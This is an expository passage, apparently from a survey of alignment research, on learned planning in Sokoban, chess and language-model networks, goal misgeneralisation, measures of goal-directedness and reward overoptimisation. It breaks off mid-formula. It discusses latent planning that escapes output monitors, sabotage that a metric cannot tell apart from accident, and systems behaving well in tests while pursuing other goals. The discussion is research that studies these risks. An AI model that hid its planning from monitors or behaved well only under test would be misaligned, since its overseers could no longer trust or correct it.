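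The effect of extra thinking time provides better evidence. The DRC solved more levels when the experimenters made it wait before its first move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) measured a 4.7% improvement when the network receives the first image of the level ten times. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that, in a retrained network, this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. With more training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve the medium levels without the extra time.

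Still, waiting would help any network that improves its answer gradually, whether or not it considers future moves. Researchers had to examine the network's computation to find out whether it was considering them.

### Reading and changing the network's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

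They looked for plans by starting from a guess that the network might label each square with what will happen there later. One label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Either label can also be "never".

The researchers tested the guess with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a network's activations (its internal numbers). Each of their main probes had only 160 parameters and read the activations at a single square, so it had little capacity to compute a plan. These probes predicted both labels far better than similar probes that read the board directly. When the researchers drew the predictions on a board, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

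The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mostly of examples. In one, the network marks a direct route for a box, then switches to a longer route when the direct one turns out to be blocked. In another, it changes which box should go to which target. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes, and as it waited, the plans that the probes read from the network predicted its later behaviour steadily better. Evaluation would produce these results, but they don't show how the network compares plans.

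To test more directly whether the probe's patterns influenced the agent's behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 that offered the same choice for pushing one box to its target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its pattern for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with patterns from untrained random probes.

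| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes sometimes worked too, and their results for the agent's route had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points. The trained probes still did better in every layer, though the comparison is weakest for box routes in the first layer. The researchers marked only the start of each long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the published examples, its internal plan changed to follow the new route.

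The plans and the benefit of waiting also developed together. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies that gained most from waiting were generally those whose plans the probes could read most accurately.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues went further and traced much of the planning process to individual parts of the network. Its three layers each have 32 *channels*, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. After inspecting all 96, they identified 59 *path channels* that hold the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes across the same square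 at different times.

The plan develops through small filters, called kernels, that compute each square's new number from the numbers around it:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the agent, and raise the numbers on nearby squares to start short pieces of path.
2. *Plan extension kernels* copy a high number to the next square along. They work forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the pieces meet. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when it can't continue.
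3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route grow.
4. Channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the strongest direction wins.

The extension kernels contain part of a world model because they encode where a box will be after a push, even though nobody trained the network to predict this.

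To test whether the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each channel carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing more channels might explain part of this difference, so they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which cut the rate by 41.3%. Long-term planning therefore relies mainly on the path channels, although the others contribute something.

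They tested the pruning step by changing the negative numbers at walls to positive ones. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative numbers also serve other purposes.

Their account also explained why the network could solve a zigzag puzzle on boards up to 15 squares wide but failed on larger boards, where the numbers faded before the path was complete. When the researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25 squares wide.

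### Whether this is a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have shown the existence of learned optimisers that act as agents. The evidence that the Sokoban network searches is strong, but Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimiser also requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is less clear that the network has one.

The training reward was 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking it off and −0.1 for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the numbers in the path channels resemble a learned measure of value. Targets contribute positive numbers, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network chooses the path with the stronger numbers. But the numbers don't account for path length, although the step penalty makes longer paths worth less.

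Researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of completion. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the gap was three squares in the long route and two in the short one, it chose the short one. The network seems to choose whichever route it can connect first, or the one with the stronger signal if both connect at the same time. In normal play it builds its routes from scratch, so shorter routes usually connect first and its choices mostly agree with the reward.

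The researchers call the difference benign. Six extra squares subtract about 0.6 points if each takes one step, and the boxes still reach their targets.

However, the experiment has another explanation. A search that extends all routes one square at a time and stops when one reaches the target will find short routes without measuring their lengths. If the Sokoban network works like this, its objective may be only to get the boxes to the targets, and its usual preference for short routes comes from how it searches. It would then have chosen the 13-square route because the search started partway through, and the choice wouldn't show that its objective differs from the one its designers intended. Taufeeque and colleagues partly agree, since they write that the preference for shorter paths is implicit in the planning process.

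In this network, the same numbers represent both a plan and how good it is, so there is no separate scoring function to inspect. Whether that counts as explicitly representing an objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The case that the network learned to search is therefore stronger than the case that it learned an objective different from the reward. Identifying such an objective is a separate problem.

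### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, without any external search. The network is a transformer, like most language models, and it processes the squares of the board as a language model processes words.

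Jenner and colleagues selected chess puzzles with a single best line of play that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's activations with activations from a different input and measures how much the output changes. Replacing the activations on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. They also found attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

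The patching result shows that information about future moves affects the network's choice, which the probe's accuracy can't show because a network can contain information it doesn't use. The study tested only positions where look-ahead was especially useful, so it doesn't establish how often the network relies on look-ahead in an ordinary game.

Choosing between plans differs from looking ahead along one line of moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that a chess network considers several sequences of moves. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how far and how much it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

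Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on what it calls "forgotten" puzzles, to learn whether look-ahead had failed or had worked normally and been overridden. Its full title states the conclusion that learned priors override look-ahead. A researcher could therefore find the right plan inside such a network and still mispredict its move.

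### Planning ahead in language models

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It can write out a plan before acting on it, and anyone can read that plan. Researchers call planning that stays in the activations *latent planning*, and a monitor that reads only the output would miss it.

Many early claims about latent planning relied on probes that predicted later words from a model's activations. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that such predictions aren't enough to show planning, because a program that prints successive even numbers is easy to predict many steps ahead but doesn't plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes between representations that a probe can use to predict future text and places in the network where changing the activations changes what the model later writes.

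Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a model's internal representation of a word to have two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word later, which they call *forward planning*, and to choose earlier words that lead up to it, which they call *backward planning*. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". That representation may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the next word would be "is" whichever city came after it, so the example probably doesn't involve backward planning.

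The best-known positive result comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Hanna and Ameisen describe the experiment, the model received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found an internal representation of "rabbit" that controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When they changed the representation, the model wrote a different line ending in a different word. Ameisen also worked on the original study.

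Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five models from the openly available Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They began with a task simpler than poetry. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". All five models did well when the correct article was "a", the more common one. Only the 14-billion-parameter model also chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models always chose "a".

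The researchers then used *transcoders*, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into features that each tend to represent one concept. The 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for "accountant" that was active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made correct uses of "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely. The changes had almost no effect on "a", which the models could choose by default.

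Hanna and Ameisen found similar features when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in a sentence about how many dogs were left. This weakens the simpler explanation that "an accountant" works as a single unit in the model, with no planning involved, because "is 1" is much less plausible as a single unit. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could often calculate the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". A similar test with Spanish articles was less successful.

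The researchers tested couplets using 985 first lines on 43 topics, generated with a larger Qwen model so that the test models couldn't have memorised them. The larger test models rhymed more than half the time. They often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words to lead up to it. Some of this backward planning appeared in ordinary prose when the researchers artificially strengthened the representation of a target word. It increased with model size, but forward planning developed faster.

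These negative results cover one family of models that are small by current standards, so they don't show that larger models write couplets in the same way. The positive results don't show that a language model is a planner in the full sense either. To choose "an" because "accountant" is coming, the model must represent a later word and adjust an earlier one, which even a pattern completer must do to produce grammatical sentences. The model doesn't have to compare several plans or score their effects on anything outside the text.

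### From a puzzle to a general agent

The Sokoban studies provide the strongest causal evidence of planning, because the researchers both damaged the network's plans and replaced them with new ones. The studies also show why probes need checking, since earlier probes had given weight to signals that merely accompany the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move by editing its activations. For the agent's own movements, edits based on those probes succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the channels the researchers had identified.

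It is less clear how far findings from a Sokoban player apply to other systems. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more independently trained networks, so the result isn't an accident of one training run. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in an agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man and in a ResNet that plays Sokoban. But the DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, so it can naturally store a path as a line of squares. A language model that books flights has no memory laid out like its task, and it may learn to plan differently or not at all. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

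Parts of the Sokoban network also remain unexplained. It sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan to save steps, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't say what determines when it switches. Sometimes a small change to an obstacle changes its route for no apparent reason.

The task also limits what the network can do with its search. Every push has a predictable result, the whole board is visible, and the only actions are moves in four directions. The network can find a route no one has demonstrated, as the safety argument about planners requires, but it can't discover a new kind of action. A general agent with access to a company's software would have many more ways to act and would have to predict much less certain results. No experiment has yet traced a complete search under those conditions inside a trained network.

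## What a learned objective is and how to identify it

It is hard to say whether the Sokoban network's objective differs from its reward, partly because people use the word "objective" to mean different things. Hubinger and colleagues separate what the designers want from three other objectives. The table applies their terms to an agent whose designers want it to find the door in a maze.

| Term | Meaning | In the maze |
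|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the designers want | The agent reaches the door |
| Training objective (or base objective) | The score that training uses to choose between networks | 1 for reaching a door, otherwise 0 |
| Mesa-objective | The score that a learned optimiser uses internally to choose between its own outputs | Unknown without looking inside |
| Behavioural objective | The objective that the system's behaviour appears to serve | Whatever best explains the agent's routes |

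Only a learned optimiser has a mesa-objective, but almost anything has a behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as the result of perfect *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backward from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it. For a bottle cap, that function might be "1 for doing what the cap does, otherwise 0", which fits perfectly but is useless because it only restates the behaviour.

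*Outer alignment* means that the training objective matches the intended goal, and *inner alignment* means that the mesa-objective matches the training objective. The support desk scored on closed tickets fails at outer alignment. Inner alignment could fail if the company instead rewarded its system only when a customer's problem was really solved, and every solved problem in training also ended with a thank-you message. The system might then learn to seek thank-you messages, and an engineer would not find the problem by checking the reward.

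Strictly, inner alignment concerns only learned optimisers. The broader term *goal misgeneralisation* applies when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This can happen in a network that does no search.

### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze in which every door happens to be red during training. The reward is

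$$O_{\text{base}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached a door, otherwise } 0$$

but in these mazes it always equals

$$O_{\text{alt}} = 1 \text{ if the agent reached something red, otherwise } 0$$

The trained agent might then face a maze with a blue door and some red objects that aren't doors. If it goes to the door, its goal has generalised correctly. But it may instead navigate just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimiser *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not in every situation it might meet later.

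More training in the original mazes can't settle which goal the agent learns. Every possible route earns the same reward under both formulas, so the training method receives the same numbers and makes the same changes to the network whichever formula the programmer typed. In terms of probability, the training data $D$ leave the odds between the two goals where they started:

$$\frac{P(\text{door}\mid D)}{P(\text{red}\mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{door})}{P(\text{red})}$$

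The odds on the right depend on the *inductive bias* of the network and the training method, meaning which goals they tend to favour. Designers can influence this bias but rarely know it in advance. Including mazes with blue doors would help, but someone would have to think of doing so.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows this failure in real networks. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else scores. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

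During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. The agent had kept its skill at the game, but its behavioural objective was closer to "move right" than to "get the coin".

The success rate alone would have hidden this by suggesting partial success. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the random levels, but an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in 55.50%. The small difference may arise because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava.

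Langosco and colleagues found that the agent generalised much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. Going by the rerun's 55.50%, an agent that only ran right would miss the coin in a little under half of those levels, losing about 1% of the total reward. That loss was apparently enough to greatly change what the network learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the training coins over the last 20% of each level also worked.

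Varied data doesn't always work so quickly. In another experiment, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner during training, the cheese was no longer always in the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent might have learned to reach the end wall rather than to move right. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The system's *critic*, which estimates future reward to help train the policy that chooses the actions, had learned something different. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. A planner that used this critic to score its plans would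 therefore tend to stop at the wall.

The agents in these experiments may not be learned optimisers. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation can each occur without the other, and that their work demonstrates only goal misgeneralisation.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

CoinRun offers a few obvious candidate goals. With a less familiar system, it helps to have a numerical measure of how well a candidate goal explains the system's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes one called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

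To calculate it, choose a candidate utility function $U$, which assigns a number to each outcome. Then imagine a family of agents that pursue $U$ with different degrees of competence $\beta$ and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, such an agent chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s])}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s])}$$

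At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and with a very large $\beta$ it almost always takes the best action. MEG measures how much better the best-fitting member of this family predicts the real policy $\pi$ than a random guess among the $|A|$ available actions does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(a\mid s) - \log\frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

With several decisions, the measure adds up these differences, and the imagined agents take later decisions into account.

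MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, the best fit is $\beta = \log 2$, which also gives an 80% chance of going toward the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

$$0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

A coin toss would give $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. If it always went toward the cheese, MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that *avoided* the cheese 80% of the time would also get 0.19, because a negative $\beta$ predicts its choices equally well.

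The score depends heavily on the choice of $U$. If $U$ can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because any such system is trivially perfect at doing whatever it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. The score can also be misleadingly low if $U$ leaves out the variable that the system really pursues.

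MEG can't separate goals that coincide in the situations tested. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" would receive equal scores. MEG also doesn't reliably separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the step as toward the outcome, so a high score doesn't show that a goal is final.

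### Whether a language model uses its abilities

The clumsy mouse raises another difficulty. It may miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell, or because it isn't trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate ability from effort by comparing a model's result with what it could achieve if it fully used the abilities it has:

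$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose choosing at random produces a 15 cm tower from two blocks, and a model would build an 18 cm tower if it used its abilities fully. If the model actually builds a 16.5 cm tower, its score is 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

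The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure each block any number of times, using a command that returned the height with a random error. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate the height of one block, which showed how accurately it could measure. The researchers then simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

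Most models performed worse than simulations that assumed full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. The models ranked in a fairly similar order across four tasks, which suggests that the score depends partly on the model, not only on the task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't bring performance up to the simulated level.

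A model may also score low because it doesn't realise how the small tasks fit into the large one, although judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood this. Developers may also have trained it to give short answers, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues measured only directedness toward the goal in the prompt, so a model could score low because it was pursuing something else. The results date from spring 2025, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies.

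### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. If it heads efficiently for a place where it wrongly believes the goal to be, an observer may conclude that it has no goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with probes like those used on the Sokoban network.

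In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, was given a text map of a grid and asked to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest, and 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

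Useless keys did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt doesn't always override this association.

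Next, they trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of squares correctly, and the positions it predicted for the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. The researchers then worked out which moves would be optimal on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures came from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

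That figure probably overstates the case. There are only four moves, and on an open floor two of them often lead toward the goal, so a wrong move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The share was 88.4% on nearly open grids but 37.4% in mazes, where fewer moves can be right by luck. The probe was also much larger than those used on the Sokoban network, so it could do more of the computation itself. A linear probe reached only 39.1% in the setting where the larger one reached 75.7%.

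The researchers could also partly predict the model's next moves from its activations. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model reasoned in writing, and 66.5% of the time just after. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere changed the model's choices only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. This is weaker evidence than in Sokoban, where researchers could redirect the network by editing its plan. The researchers found information about the goal inside the model, but did not isolate an objective that selects the moves.

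### Inconsistent errors

All these methods look for a goal. Perhaps many failures of AI systems don't serve one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much the answers differ between attempts. A model that consistently pursues a wrong goal should show bias. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 (the same mistake every time) to 1 (no consistent mistake).

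They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the *same* question. Attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate.

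Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the minimum of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

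They predict that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than like competent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue that a language model is a system whose state changes from word to word, that very few such systems act as optimisers, and that training one to act as an optimiser takes considerable effort.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. It is a proportion, so a model with almost no errors can still have a very high score. A calculation for a single pass-or-fail test makes the problem clear. If an agent passes with probability $p$, its average error is $1-p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so

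$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

An agent that fails one run in twenty scores 0.95 on this measure, whether it fails by accident or sabotages those runs on purpose. The measure is more informative over many tests. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another scores 0, while one that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, even though their success rates are the same. But the measure still only captures whether failures repeat, and an agent with a harmful goal might act on it only when it saw an opportunity.

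RobertM also disputes the claims about model size, since in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. RobertM answers the argument about optimisers with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. Very few possible systems produce grammatical English either, but training finds them because developers aim for it. Developers are also working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods.

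In a reply written on their behalf, the researchers accepted part of this criticism. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence" but keeps the prediction about industrial accidents.

*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about longer reasoning too. It argues that a short argument may be able to make only a few of a question's answers look plausible, while a long one can support more of them. If so, longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

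The tested models often made different mistakes on repeated attempts, which is a reason not to infer a hidden goal from one bad run. The measurements provide little evidence about what a system would do with a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues split bias into a part caused by failing to learn the training objective and a part caused by a training objective that differs from the intended one. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks but worry that it would dominate in capable systems trained on poorly specified objectives.

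### Many tendencies instead of one goal

Another reason to doubt that a model has a single objective is that training may produce many tendencies, each active in certain contexts, an idea often called shard theory. The model that fetched useless keys fits this idea, because the sight of a key seemed to trigger a habit that competed with the goal in the prompt. Another agent of Langosco and colleagues also fits. It earned rewards only for opening chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

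Neither case rules out a single objective. A planner that gave some value to keys would behave similarly, and a mistaken belief about the game's rules might also explain the behaviour. To distinguish planning from habit, researchers could vary how far the agent has to go for the key. An agent that weighs the key against the extra steps should give up at a certain distance, whereas a habit triggered by seeing a key might depend more on how visible the key is.

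A system with many tendencies could still be dangerous. A commenter on RobertM's post distinguishes how well a system's parts work together, relative to how well they could, from how much the system can coordinate in total. Google, for example, is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more. The commenter concludes that a powerful AI system might have no overall purpose and still have views about how things should be, which could be enough to put human wishes at risk. But the argument about planners needs more than this, because if a system's tendencies change with each context, an error in one of them won't direct its behaviour everywhere.

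### Evidence that a system has a given objective

The evidence required depends on the claim. To say that a system behaves *as if* it had a certain objective, researchers need tests in which the plausible objectives lead to different actions. The claimed objective should predict the system's choices in new situations better than a baseline for accidental success, such as the rate at which an agent that cannot see coins collects them. Researchers also have to check the system's abilities and information, since a lack of either can look like a different goal. Within CoinRun levels, the CoinRun study meets much of this standard for the objective "move right".

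To show that a network has a mesa-objective, researchers would have to find the search inside it, find what ranks the candidates, and show that changing the ranking changes the network's choices as predicted, in both familiar and new situations. This would be easy with PlaNet's reward model. In the Sokoban network, researchers have found the search but no separate ranking to edit. In GPT-OSS-20B, they have found only maps and fragments of plans.

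A claim that a deployed system has a *lasting* objective also needs evidence that the objective persists across changes in prompt, task and random sampling. Good behaviour in tests isn't enough because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with a different goal might behave well whenever doing so served that goal.

A candidate objective is easier to reject than to confirm. The permeable wall was enough to reject "reach the wall" as a description of the CoinRun policy, but the results of any finite set of tests will fit more than one objective. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, although every earlier test with a yellow line would have suggested that it was looking for lines.

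## What happens when a wrong objective is optimised harder

Researchers can often study the effects of a wrong objective without knowing exactly what it is, by strengthening the search and measuring the results. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a search selects for a high score. Engineers often add pressure to improve a system, for example by letting a planner compare more plans. Extra pressure on a proxy may help at first and do harm later, do harm from the start, or keep helping, depending on how the proxy is wrong.

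### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N sampling* is a simple way to vary the optimisation pressure. A program draws N candidates from a source such as a language model, scores each with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 there is no selection.

Suppose the support desk draws N plans from the imitator of its staff and carries out the one that closes the most tickets. As before, the imitator proposes plan A (working properly) 90% of the time, B (easy tickets only) 9.9% and C (closing the queue unread) 0.1%. The desk carries out B if no draw is C and at least one is B, which happens with probability $0.999^N - 0.9^N$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of this calculation.

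| N | Chance of plan C | Mean tickets closed (proxy) | Mean true value | Actual divergence | $\log N - (N-1)/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 21 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 28 | 15 | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 46 | −5 | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 137 | −121 | 4.56 | 5.91 |

The proxy score improves in every row while the true value gets worse. At N = 10 most of the loss comes from plan B, which the program now chooses 64% of the time. By N = 100 the rare disaster accounts for most of it. The rows differ only in the number of candidates, with the same imitator, proxy and plans throughout.

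The last two columns measure how far selection has moved the system from its original behaviour. They use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which for an original distribution $\pi_0$ and a new distribution $\pi$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero if nothing has changed. If the system now always does something it used to do once in a thousand times, the divergence is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. (All logarithms here are natural.)

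The formula in the last column comes from replacing each candidate's score with its percentile $u$, a number between 0 and 1. Without selection, every percentile is equally likely. The highest of N draws has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

In general, this formula gives only an upper limit, as Beirami and colleagues proved, though researchers long treated it as exact. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selecting for 1 can never produce a divergence above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but the formula grows without bound as N increases. For the ticket imitator, the true limit is 6.9. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that the formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores have a continuous,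 strictly increasing distribution, so that ties never occur. It is close for a language model that writes long answers, as long as N is small enough that the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice.

Divergence grows slowly with $N$, and so does the benefit. Beirami and colleagues also show that the proxy scores the best of $N$ draws above a single fresh draw at most $N/(N+1)$ of the time. The best of 9 candidates can therefore win up to 90% of these comparisons, and the best of 99 up to 99%.

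### Why the winner disappoints

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Several mechanisms can produce this effect, and harder optimisation affects them differently.

The mildest is noise. Suppose each score is an answer's real quality plus a random error. An answer can win by being good or by being lucky, so the winner tends to be both, and its score overstates its quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, an answer with score $\hat{x}$ has an expected quality of

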